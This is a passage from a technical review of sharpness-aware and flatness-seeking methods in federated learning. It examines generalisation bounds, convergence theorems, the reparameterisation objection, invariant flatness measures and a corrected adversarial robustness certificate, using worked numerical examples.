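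A model can be more accurate on corrupted images without being more robust, because one that does better on clean images should usually do better on corrupted ones too. On clean CIFAR-10 images at α = 0 with twenty clients per round, FedASAM was 7.6 points more accurate than FedAvg. The comparison at α = 100 is more informative because the clean accuracies of all six methods were within 0.4 points of each other. An advantage for ASAM there would be much harder to explain by clean accuracy, but it still wouldn't show that flatness was the cause.

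### Adversarial inputs and malicious clients

Controlled tests of flatness-seeking federated methods against malicious clients or adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, are hard to find, although some may exist. Jin and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious clients, noting that attacks tend to come in bursts or at intervals, whereas channel noise is constant and affects nearly every client.

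Flatness offers little protection against an attacker who can send any weights. Suppose ten equally weighted clients take part, nine honest ones return 1.0 for some weight, and the attacker wants the average to be 5. The attacker can achieve this by returning 41, and no realistic flat region is wide enough to absorb the change in the average. A subtler attacker might move the weights only slightly, so that the model fails on a few chosen inputs. Those failures would barely change the average loss, and a flat minimum could make the attack harder to notice because performance on other inputs would hardly change.

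Clipping is more useful here. With the clipping limit of 0.2 and the 50 clients per round that Shi and colleagues used, one client's update can move the shared model by at most 0.004 in a round, whether the model is sharp or flat. The server would have to do the clipping, because in DP-FedSAM the clients clip their own updates and a malicious one could skip that step.

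## What the theorems prove about flatness

The federated experiments do not separate the effect of flatness from that of reduced client drift, so a proof that flat models generalise would be valuable. Several papers on federated SAM include theorems that seem to provide one. Some are generalisation bounds, which limit a trained model's error on new data, and others are convergence theorems, which describe where training ends up. Other papers examine whether averaging models favours flat minima even without SAM.

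### The PAC-Bayes bound

The best-known route from flatness to generalisation is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It concerns a model with random weights. Before seeing the data, one picks a distribution P over weights, called the prior. After training, one picks a second distribution Q, such as the trained weights plus noise. For losses between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples from one distribution, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

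average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. Foret and colleagues used this bound to motivate SAM. Their P is a Gaussian centred on zero, and their Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, with standard deviation σ in each of the k weights. If P has the best possible width,

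KL = (k/2) · log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²))

The best width depends on w, which is unknown before training. Foret and colleagues therefore fix a list of widths in advance and prove that the bound holds for all of them at once, which adds only small terms to the bound.

Flatness affects the bound through σ. More noise lowers the KL term but raises the training loss, by about ½σ² · trace(H) at a minimum, so a flatter minimum allows more noise for the same rise in loss. Suppose two models each have 100 weights with ‖w‖² = 100 and 10,000 training examples, and their Hessian traces are 100 and 1,000. If the noise may raise the training loss by 0.05, the flatter model can use σ² = 0.001 and the sharper one only 0.0001. With δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.134 for the flatter model and 0.154 for the sharper one. The flatter model has the better guarantee, but a tenfold difference in curvature changes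 it by only 0.02 because σ appears inside a logarithm.

### From random noise to the worst neighbour

SAM uses the worst nearby weights instead of random ones, so Foret and colleagues needed two more steps. One was to assume that adding random noise to the weights does not lower the average test loss, which lets the bound apply to the unperturbed model. To second order, this means the Hessian trace of the test loss is not negative at w. They expect the assumption to hold for a fully trained model but not for arbitrary weights.

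They then replaced the average over noise with a maximum. Gaussian noise in k dimensions has a length close to σ√k, so they chose σ small enough that the noise stays within a distance ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. Inside that distance, the average loss can't exceed the worst loss. The result is

L_D(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) + √[(k log(1 + c‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 log(n/δ) + smaller terms) / (n − 1)]

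where c is only slightly above 1 for a large network.

Taking the maximum makes the bound much looser. With σ = ρ/√k, random noise raises the loss by about ρ² · trace/(2k), while the worst perturbation raises it by ρ²λmax/2. These quantities can rank models in opposite orders, as they did for the earlier pair of 100-weight networks. If those networks have equal weight norms and training losses, the noise version of the bound is lower for the network with the higher λmax, and the worst-case version is lower for the other. The proof therefore supports low average curvature more directly than low λmax.

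### What an upper bound leaves open

The bound is too loose to be informative for networks of realistic size. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the weight vector has length 50 and ρ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 55, while the loss can't exceed 1. Foret and colleagues note in their proof that the bound is trivial whenever ‖w‖² exceeds ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1). For this network, the bound is trivial unless ρ is more than seven times the length of the weight vector, and a perturbation that large would almost certainly destroy the model's accuracy.

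An upper bound on test loss can rank models incorrectly even if it looks tight. Suppose the bound is 0.3 for model A and 0.5 for model B, while their actual test losses are 0.25 and 0.1. Both bounds hold, but model B has the lower loss despite its higher bound. Ranking the models would require either a lower bound as well or evidence that the gap between the upper bound and the actual loss is about the same for both.

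The bound also needs the norm term. Without it, the inequality would be L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + sharpness. The sharpness of any model with a continuous loss vanishes as ρ approaches zero, so this inequality would imply that no model overfits. In the actual theorem, ‖w‖²/ρ² grows as ρ shrinks, which prevents this. If a flat network memorises its training data and fails on new data, like the one Wen and colleagues constructed, the complexity term in a valid bound must be large enough to account for that failure.

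SAM doesn't minimise the bound, because Foret and colleagues replaced the norm term with an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖². They did this because the term's exact form depends heavily on details of the proof. Since the bound includes the norm term, a lower λmax or a lower sharpness improves the guarantee only if the weights haven't grown enough to cancel the gain. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) derive a PAC-Bayes bound for a sharpness measure that doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled.

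Foret and colleagues' bound can cover a federated model if the pooled examples are independent draws from the combined distribution. The bound then uses the maximum loss under a single perturbation of the shared model, as in Sun and Tao's shared objective. FedSAM's objective perturbs the model separately for each client and is never smaller than this shared maximum, so a low value at the shared weights also limits the maximum. Local flatness therefore supports a guarantee for the shared model, but the link is loose when clients' gradients cancel.

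### Margin bounds for FedSAM and FedSMOO

Qu and colleagues proved a different kind of bound for FedSAM, based on margins. An example's margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin is an error. For a network with q layers of h units and n training examples per client, the bound has the form

error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + O[(A q² h log(qh) · Q + log terms) / (γ²n)]

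Q = (Π_j ‖W_j‖) · Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F² / ‖W_j‖

Here A is an upper bound on the length of the inputs, and W_j is the weight matrix of layer j. Its spectral norm ‖W_j‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and its Frobenius norm ‖W_j‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

The printed theorem omits a square root that appears in the lemma on which Qu and colleagues base their proof. With the square root restored, the second term shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of examples held by a single client. With 100 clients holding 500 images each, a bound that used all 50,000 images could have a second term about ten times smaller.

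This theorem assumes flatness. It requires that the SAM perturbation change the network's output by at most γ/8 on any input, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.8. SAM limits the length of the perturbation but doesn't enforce this limit on the output. The theorem also concerns the average error of N differently perturbed networks, one per client, rather than the error of the shared model that people will use.

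Sun and colleagues addressed that mismatch in their bound for FedSMOO by applying the same perturbation s to the shared model on every client's data:

error at w + s ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ at w + s + O(√[(q²A²h log(qh) · V + log terms) / ((n − 1)γ²)])

V = (Π_j ‖W_j‖²) · Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F² / ‖W_j‖²

In this formula, n is the total number of examples across clients. The formula includes neither λmax nor the Hessian trace. V depends only on the weights, and the data enter through the margins. Sun and Tao point out that curvature measurements give neither V nor the margins.

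Curvature can change a great deal without changing the main part of the bound. If a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.99, doubling its last layer raises the difference between the scores from 4.6 to 9.2 and the probability to 0.9999. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that difference falls about a hundredfold, from 0.0099 to 0.0001. V becomes four times as large, but all the margins double, so one can double γ without changing the share of examples below it. The ratio V/γ², which is the main part of the bound, then stays the same if we ignore the small perturbation s.

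Sharpness can still affect the bound, because a harmful perturbation s would leave more training examples with small margins at w + s. But s is a single perturbation, so good margins at w + s do not rule out worse margins under other perturbations.

Margin bounds of this type depend on properties of the trained weights, whatever method produced them, so a theorem for FedSMOO is not evidence that it generalises better than FedAvg. That would require showing that FedSMOO reaches larger margins or a smaller V/γ². Both theorems also apply to plain layered networks, while the ResNet-18 in the experiments has skip connections and normalisation. The bounds can also be too large to be useful. In an 18-layer network where each layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product in V is 4¹⁸, about 7 × 10¹⁰. With γ = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound would be far above 100% unless the constant hidden in the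 O were tiny.

### What convergence theorems guarantee

Convergence theorems for federated SAM concern the length of the gradient. In Sun and Tao's restatement, the theorem for FedSMOO has the form

average over rounds of ‖∇L(z_t)‖² ≤ C₁/T + C₂L_g²ρ²

where z_t is the average of the active clients' models, T is the number of rounds and L_g limits how fast the clients' gradients can change. If ρ is of order 1/√(mT), with m active clients per round, both terms shrink at least as fast as 1/T.

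L is the ordinary training loss, so the theorem guarantees that training approaches stationary points, where the gradient is zero, but not that those points are flat. The losses 10w²/2 and w²/2 are both stationary at w = 0, but the first has ten times the curvature of the second.

The shrinking ρ matters because sharpness at a minimum is about ρ²λmax/2. With ten active clients and 800 rounds, 1/√(mT) is about 0.011, and a λmax of 100 adds only 0.006 to the loss. As T grows, SAM's objective approaches the ordinary one. The theorem therefore shows that training with SAM still converges if the radius is small enough.

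In practice, ρ stays fixed. Sun and colleagues used ρ = 0.1 for FedSMOO and measured a λmax of 107 on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. Since L_g can't be smaller than λmax, L_g²ρ² is at least 115. The theorem would then allow a squared gradient of 115 times C₂ even after infinitely many rounds. Sun and Tao write that a guarantee at a fixed radius "would require a separate argument". The theorem also assumes that clients solve their local problems exactly, which they don't do in a limited number of steps.

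A fixed radius can keep FedSAM from reaching the minimum of the average loss. For the earlier clients with losses w²/2 and 9(w − 1)²/2, FedSAM's objective is lowest at w = 0.9 + 0.8ρ. The gradient of the average loss there is 4ρ, so its square is 16ρ², or 0.04 for ρ = 0.05. Shrinking ρ towards zero removes this remainder, which longer training can't do.

Qu and colleagues also let ρ shrink in proportion to 1/√T. When all N clients take part and each makes K local steps, the leading term in their bound is of order 1/√(TKN). They note that this matches the best earlier rates for methods without SAM, so it gives SAM no theoretical advantage in speed. With only S clients per round, the leading term becomes √K/√(TS), so quadrupling the local steps doubles it. Their proof treats the loss at w as equal to the worst loss near w, which becomes accurate only as ρ approaches zero.

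The 2025 theorem for FedNSAM follows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues set ρ = 1/√T and bound the ordinary gradient at the point to which momentum is about to move the model. They prove a faster convergence rate than FedSAM's, but the improvement comes from momentum, and they prove nothing about curvature.

### Flatness from local steps

Averaging may favour flat minima even without SAM. The evidence comes from local SGD, in which several processors each run SGD and periodically average their weights. This is like FedAvg, except that the processors normally all draw on the same data. Local SGD sometimes reaches higher test accuracy than SGD that averages at every step, and researchers have disagreed about when this happens.

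A simple example shows how noise could lead to flatter minima. Let the loss be (1 + v²)u²/2. The minima form a valley along u = 0, and the curvature across it, 1 + v², is lowest at v = 0. Without noise, training stops wherever it reaches the valley floor. Noise keeps pushing u away from zero, which creates a gradient along v. If u² averages 0.01, this gradient averages 0.01v and moves the weights towards v = 0, where the valley is flattest. With a learning rate of 0.1, v shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 690 steps to halve.

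Now suppose ten processors share the work. If they average at every step, the noise in u has a tenth of the variance, and v takes about 6,900 steps to halve. If they instead take many local steps between averages, each one keeps nearly the full noise for most of that time, so all ten drift faster towards the flat end. Averaging then reduces the error in u, because their movements in u are independent, but preserves the drift in v, which they share.

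Gu (2023), in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, analysed this kind of drift in general. Gu used a stochastic differential equation, which describes small random steps as continuous motion, to show how noise moves the weights once they are close to a connected set of minima. Local SGD drifts more strongly than SGD, so it can reduce sharpness faster. In Gu's experiments, local SGD generalised better only when the learning rate was small and training lasted long enough.

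The need for long training fits the valley example, where the drift is slow and begins only near the valley floor. Many federated runs on heterogeneous data probably end before they get near it.

### Disagreement between models as a perturbation

Decentralised SGD has no server, and clients average their weights only with their neighbours, so their models never become identical. Sun and Tao note that some analyses, such as a 2023 one by Zhu and colleagues, relate this method to average-direction SAM, which lowers the average loss over random perturbations instead of the worst loss. In this view, the differences between clients' models act as regularisation.

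A short calculation shows why. Write each client's model as w̄ + ε_k, where w̄ is the mean of all the models, so the ε_k average to zero. If all clients have the same loss L, the average of their gradients is approximately the gradient of

L(w̄) + ½ trace(HΣ)

where H is the Hessian at w̄ and Σ, treated as fixed, is the average of ε_kε_kᵀ. The clients behave as if they were minimising the loss plus a penalty on curvature. If they disagree equally in every direction, with variance σ², the penalty is ½σ² · trace(H). This is the same rise in training loss that appears in the PAC-Bayes bound, and no client has to take an uphill step to produce it. The calculation also applies to local SGD between averages.

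Stability theory appears to support the opposite conclusion. Uniform stability measures how much the loss on a test example can change when one training example changes, and a stable method has a small expected generalisation gap. Sun and Tao give stability bounds for training with a server and for decentralised training, the latter with a penalty for imperfect averaging. For 100 clients, all participating, on a network where each exchange at least halves the disagreement, one choice of step sizes makes the decentralised bound 11 times as large. The two results don't contradict each other, because the stability bound is an upper limit and ignores any benefit from flatter minima.

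### Identical and heterogeneous clients

Liu and colleagues state that local steps and heterogeneous data usually make the shared model sharper, which seems to conflict with Gu's result. The calculation above suggests an explanation, because it assumed that all clients have the same loss. If their losses differ, the average gradient also contains

Σ_k p_k H_k ε_k

where p_k is client k's weight in the average and H_k is its Hessian. When all the H_k are equal, this term vanishes because the deviations average to zero. Otherwise it usually remains and pulls the model away from the minimum of the average loss.

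For the clients with losses w²/2 and 9(w − 1)²/2, full local training takes the models to 0 and 1, so w̄ = 0.5 and the deviations are −0.5 and 0.5. The extra term is ½ × 1 × (−0.5) + ½ × 9 × 0.5 = 2. The gradient of the average loss at 0.5 is −2, so the two cancel and FedAvg stays at 0.5 because of client drift, which is unrelated to finding a flatter minimum.

The drift term grows in proportion to the disagreement, while the flatness penalty grows with its square. When the disagreement is small, the drift term therefore dominates unless the clients' Hessians are nearly equal. The drift term can be zero even when clients have different data. For example, two clients with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2 have different optima but the same curvature. Real clients with different classes are unlikely to have such similar curvature. Any extension of Gu's result to heterogeneous clients has to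 account for the drift term.

The term shows that heterogeneous clients can stop at the wrong point, but that point may be sharper or flatter than the right one, so the term doesn't imply that drift always leads to a sharper model. Strong heterogeneity more than doubled FedAvg's measured λmax in the compression experiments but slightly lowered it in the 2022 CIFAR-100 experiments.

In the same CIFAR-100 experiments, adding a second local pass per round raised λmax even when clients were nearly identical and drift should have been small. This isn't a fair test of Gu's result about local steps, however, because the second pass also doubled the total training, and λmax tends to increase during training. A fair test would fix the total number of gradient steps and vary only how often clients average their models, with identical data in one set of runs and heterogeneous data in another.

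## The reparameterisation objection and the measures built to answer it

Most federated studies of flatness report λmax or plot the loss surface. But two networks that make the same prediction on every input can have very different values of λmax. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to argue that common definitions of flatness cannot by themselves explain generalisation.

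### Rescaling a network without changing its predictions

The main argument for the reparameterisation objection concerns rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. This reparameterisation changes the weights but leaves every prediction, and therefore the test error, the same.

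The smallest example has one ReLU with incoming weight a > 0 and outgoing weight b. For an input of 1 the network outputs ab. If the target is 1, the squared-error loss is

L = (ab − 1)²/2

Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and all these minima give the same function. At each minimum, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With ρ = 0.05, the sharpness is about 0.0026 at the first point and 0.125 at the second.

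Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of such a network with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large λmax. The same holds for the trace, and in deep networks many eigenvalues can grow at once. Measuring the size of the low-loss region, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition suggests, fails for a different reason. In the example, this region extends along the curve ab = 1 forever and has infinite area, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat.

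Rescaling can't push λmax below 2 in this example, because a² + b² is at least 2ab. Curvature has no such lower limit in layers that normalise their weights. If a layer divides its weights by their length, multiplying the weights by 10 leaves the layer's output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by 100. Dinh and colleagues work this out for weight normalisation and expect a similar result for batch normalisation, which many image networks use.

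### What the objection rules out

The objection shows that raw curvature alone cannot determine generalisation. If one network generalises better than another, it can be reparameterised without changing its outputs so that it is sharper than the other network but still generalises better.

Despite the reparameterisation objection, curvature and test error may still be related among trained networks, because training doesn't pick a point on the curve ab = 1 at random. Gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − b² almost constant, so a run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1). A run has to start very unbalanced to end near (10, 0.1). Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, also favours (1, 1). Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/λmax. This limit is 1 at (1, 1) and 0.02 at (10, 0.1). Networks trained in similar ways may therefore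 have similar scales, and differences in their curvature could still help predict test error. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well have tended to be flatter.

The objection also does not contradict the PAC-Bayes bound. Both points have the same test error, and the bound gives a valid upper limit on it at each. The limit is looser at (10, 0.1), where the weight vector is longer and tolerates less noise.

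Raw curvature also remains the right measure when the weights themselves will change by a fixed amount, as when a noisy radio link corrupts them. The networks at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make the same predictions, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight raises the loss by about 0.0001 at the first and 0.005 at the second.

### Averaging rescaled clients

Dinh and colleagues considered one network at a time. Federated averaging complicates the picture, as a calculation with the same two weights illustrates. (It is a constructed example, not a finding from a federated experiment.)

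Suppose one client returns the weights (10, 0.1) and another returns (0.1, 10). Both compute the same function and have zero loss. Their average, (5.05, 5.05), outputs 25.5 instead of 1 and has a loss of about 300. The choice between equivalent sets of weights therefore affects the averaged model, even though it doesn't affect what a single finished network computes.

Applying the same rescaling to every client does not change the function the averaged model computes. Clients at (1.2, 1) and (0.8, 1) average to (1, 1). If both multiply their first weight by 10 and divide their second by 10, they become (12, 0.1) and (8, 0.1), which average to (10, 0.1). All three models compute the same functions as before, but the shared model's λmax has risen from 2 to 100.01. A server could do this after the last round without changing the predictions. Doing it during training would matter, because a learning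 rate of 0.1 is stable at (1, 1) but unstable at (10, 0.1).

The common rescaling also raises the flatness distance (the mean squared distance between the client models and their average) from 0.04 to 4, but it does not change how much a client's loss rises when averaging moves its model. A move δ away from a minimum raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. Moving from (1, 1) by (0.2, 0) raises it by 0.02. After rescaling, the move is (2, 0) from (10, 0.1), and the loss again rises by ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02. The argument that flat client minima make averaging less harmful therefore still holds, provided that one measures curvature along the actual move instead of relying on λmax or distance alone.

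Reordering a network's hidden units changes neither its function nor its Hessian eigenvalues, but averaging the reordered network with the original can produce a different function. For example, a network with two ReLUs, incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1) outputs its input unchanged. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1). The average of the two networks has only zero weights, so it always outputs 0. FedAvg limits this problem by starting all clients from the same weights in each round.

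### Adaptive sharpness

One reply to the objection is the adaptive sharpness of Kwon and colleagues, which uses the same scaled neighbourhood as their training method, ASAM:

max over ‖T_w⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

where T_w is again the diagonal matrix of absolute weights |w_i|. Their proof of invariance is short. Let A be a diagonal matrix with positive entries that rescales the weights without changing the loss, so that L(Aw) = L(w) for all w. Then T_Aw = A·T_w. Write any change at the rescaled weights as ε = Aε′. It follows that

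T_Aw⁻¹ε = T_w⁻¹A⁻¹Aε′ = T_w⁻¹ε′

so ε is within the limit at Aw exactly when ε′ is within the limit at w. The losses also match, because L(Aw + Aε′) = L(w + ε′). Both maxima run over the same set of losses and are therefore equal.

For small ρ, adaptive sharpness at a minimum is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the scaled Hessian T·H·T. In the two-weight network, the entries of this matrix are a²b², ab, ab and a²b². They all equal 1 when ab = 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

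The version people use is not exactly invariant, because its T includes the small constant mentioned earlier. With FedASAM's value of 0.2, the scaled eigenvalue is 2.88 at (1, 1) and 10.04 at (10, 0.1), which narrows the gap between the two points from fiftyfold to 3.5-fold. Keskar and colleagues' 2016 measure was already partly adaptive because it let each weight change in proportion to |w_i| + 1, but the added 1 leaves it open to the same objection.

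Kwon and colleagues point out that sharpness also depends on translations of the biases, and that removing this dependence requires a fixed constant for each bias in T. But rescaling a hidden unit also multiplies its bias, and a fixed constant doesn't change with it. Element-wise scaling therefore can't make the measure exactly invariant to both bias translation and rescaling.

### Relative flatness

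Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, measure the curvature of one layer and weight it by that layer's weights. They write the network as g(Wφ(x)), where φ(x) contains the features that the earlier layers compute from the input x, W is the chosen layer's weight matrix, and g is the rest of the network. Their starting point is the identity

W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ

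Changing the features by Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights by WA. Since this weight change is proportional to W, larger weights should count for more:

κ = Σ_{s,s′} (w_s · w_{s′}) · trace(H_{s,s′})

Here w_s is row s of W, and H_{s,s′} contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and s′. Despite the name, a low κ means a flat minimum. If W is the outgoing weight in the two-weight network, κ = b² × a² = 1 at every minimum.

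Linear regression with squared error shows how much the weighting matters. The Hessian depends only on the inputs, so λmax and the trace are the same for every fit. Relative flatness κ, however, is a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty that ridge regression uses to reduce overfitting.

The link to generalisation needs two conditions. Small changes to an example's features must not change its correct label, and the neighbourhoods of the training examples must represent the whole distribution well. Under these conditions, Petzka and colleagues show that the generalisation gap at a minimum is at most about δ²κ/(2m), where m is the number of features and δ is the relative size of the feature changes. Their general bound, which doesn't assume good representation, shrinks as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of examples. For 50,000 images and the 512 features of a ResNet-18's last layer, this factor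 is 0.96, and ten times as much data would reduce it by less than 1%. Petzka and colleagues expect real data to be much more favourable than this worst case.

κ does not change when one rescales whole layers, or single units outside the feature layer. Rescaling single units within the feature layer does change it. With features (1, 1), weights (1, 1) and squared error, κ is proportional to (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives 1.01 × 101 = 102, although the output is the same. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training data. (Their theorem calls the spread a variance, but only the standard deviation cancels the rescaling.)

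Growth of the output layer is a different problem, because it changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted classes. With two classes and a single feature, κ for one example is s²p(1 − p), where s is the difference between the class scores and p is the probability of the correct class. Doubling the last layer in the earlier example, which raised p from 0.99 to 0.9999, lowers κ from 0.21 to 0.0086 without changing accuracy. Adaptive sharpness for small ρ falls for the same reason.

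Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, proved a related result for neural collapse, a state late in training in which the features of each class converge to a single point. In that state, an upper bound on κ falls exponentially as the output layer's weights grow. Cross-entropy training encourages this growth because higher confidence lowers the loss on examples the network already classifies correctly, so a low κ may reflect longer training.

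### Fisher information and symmetry quotients

Instead of correcting for rescaling alone, one can measure curvature relative to how much the predictions change. Ahmed and colleagues use

S = trace(G⁻¹H)

where G is the Fisher information matrix. It averages the products of the gradients of the log-probabilities, so a direction has a large value in G if moving along it changes the predicted probabilities a lot. A smooth change of coordinates with Jacobian J turns H into J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ at a minimum, and G into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. G⁻¹H then becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same trace. This proof covers far more than rescaling, but it requires G to have an inverse.

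Networks with a rescaling symmetry violate that requirement. In the two-weight network, for example, moving along the curve ab = 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, so G has a zero eigenvalue. One could leave out such directions, but the measure may then be uninformative. If the network's output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, G equals H in this example and S is 1 at every minimum. G also equals H in any network that fits its training data exactly under squared error, provided that both matrices use the training inputs. S then counts the directions that affect the training predictions, however badly the network generalises.

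The experiments use an approximation that keeps only the diagonal entries of both matrices and adds a damping constant to those of the Fisher matrix G. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't exactly invariant. Their MNIST results suggest that it may hardly be invariant, because it stays close to 500 times the Hessian trace. With batches of 128, the estimate is 12,285 and the trace is 24.6. With batches of 512, they are 71,656 and 143.7. One would expect a constant ratio if the damping outweighed nearly all the Fisher entries, since the estimate would then be roughly the Hessian trace multiplied by a constant.

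In their PAC-Bayes bound as printed, S appears in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises. This contradicts the conclusion in the accompanying text that flatter minima generalise better.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the redundancy before measuring flatness. The method chooses a group of symmetries, such as rescaling or reordering hidden units, and treats all weight settings they connect as a single point in a space called a quotient. In the two-weight network, each curve of constant ab becomes one point with coordinate u = ab, and the loss is (u − 1)²/2. Quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian in this space.

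For networks that fit the training data exactly under squared error, Miyagawa proves that if SGD in the quotient space is stable near a solution, quotient flatness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Miyagawa also proves that low quotient flatness limits how fast the output changes with the input, which limits the test error under further conditions on the data. In an experiment with 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size satisfied the flatness bound, which checks the theorem but doesn't test whether flat networks generalise.

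Measuring curvature in the quotient space requires a metric, a rule for measuring distances, which the symmetries alone don't provide. If the metric makes distances near one function ten times longer, the curvature of the loss there falls by a factor of 100. Comparisons between different functions therefore depend on the choice of metric. The stability theorem also concerns SGD in the quotient space, which differs from ordinary SGD. For example, for the same error, a small step of ordinary gradient descent changes the product ab about 50 times as much at (a, b) = (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

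The theorems apply poorly to heterogeneous federated training. They assume that the model fits all the data exactly, so every client's gradient is zero and client drift has stopped, but many federated runs end long before that point.

### The softmax shift

Exact relative flatness is expensive to compute for large networks, so researchers have used a simpler upper bound. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked with the last layer of a classifier trained with cross-entropy. For one example the bound is

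B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

where h contains the last layer's input features, p the predicted class probabilities, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The last factor is close to zero when the network is confident. The exact value is

κ = ‖h‖² · trace(WᵀPW), with P = diag(p) − ppᵀ

and it is never larger than B.

Opazo showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026) that B can change without limit while the classifier's output probabilities stay the same. Softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector v to every row of W adds v·h to every score, so the probabilities don't change.

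Suppose there are two classes, a single feature h = 1 and weights (0, 0.693), which give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Adding 10 to both weights gives (10, 10.693) and the same probabilities. But ‖W‖² rises about 446-fold, from 0.48 to 214, and so does B, because it includes the weight factor that protects it against layer rescaling. κ, λmax and the Hessian trace do not change.

The fix subtracts the average row from every row before computing ‖W‖². In the example this gives (−0.347, 0.347) and ‖W‖² = 0.24. Opazo proves that centring gives the lowest B any shift can reach, and that this B is still an upper bound on κ. The bound can be loose. In ten small transformers trained on modular addition, it was 103 to 108 times κ.

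The shift is modest in ordinary trained networks. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, B started 10% to 12% above its centred value, and weight decay then made the two converge. But a common convention in statistics sets the row of one reference class to zero, and Opazo proves that this makes B twice its centred value, on average over the possible reference classes.

### The robustness certificate

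Walter and colleagues used B to derive a certificate, a radius within which no change to an input can raise its loss by more than a chosen tolerance. They bounded how far an input change can move the features, then treated the feature change as a change in the last layer's weights and expanded the loss into linear, quadratic and cubic terms. They dropped the linear term at a minimum of the loss, which left a quadratic term containing B and a small cubic term.

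Dropping the linear term is a mistake because the gradient at a minimum is zero on average over the training set, but usually not for each example. Opazo gives a case with three training examples that all have the input 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The weights (0, 0.693) minimise the average loss because they give class 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference (class 1 minus class 0) is -1/3 for each class-1 example and 2/3 for the class-0 example, so the three gradients sum to zero although none of them is zero.

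Moving the input of a class-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the maximum rise of 0.000011 given by the published expression. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the certificate gives a radius of 0.0299. The move of 0.01 is within that radius, but it raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

This error is separate from the softmax shift. If the shift inflates B, it only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, which would be safe if the rest of the derivation were correct.

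Opazo restores the linear term and replaces ‖W‖ with D, the largest distance between two rows of W, which a common shift leaves unchanged. For a feature change d and a gradient g of the example's loss with respect to its features,

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖·‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

In the three-example case, g has length 0.231 and D is 0.693. The repaired bound for a move of 0.01 is 0.002317, just above the true rise of 0.002316. The radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 shrinks to about 0.0004, roughly a seventieth of the published value.

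The missing term also matters in real networks. Opazo changed the features of 2,048 test images in each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets, moving them in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the change was 0.1% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the quadratic term in every case, and the linear term was typically 10.6 times as large as the quadratic one. The repaired bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It was nearly exact for the smallest changes but typically 38 times too high for changes of 1%. The bound covers only changes to the features, so a guarantee for the input image requires a separate limit on how fast the features can change as the image changes.

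Some of Walter and colleagues' other conclusions don't depend on the certificate. They observed that attacks often move an image into a flat region where the network is confident and wrong, and concluded that flatness protects only locally. A softmax shift multiplies B by the same factor for every input to a given network, so it can't change which of two inputs has the larger B, but comparisons of B between networks are less reliable.

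### The grokking experiment

Han and colleagues used the same bound to ask whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training set perfectly but starts to generalise only much later. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the flatness measure stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply at about the time validation accuracy rose.

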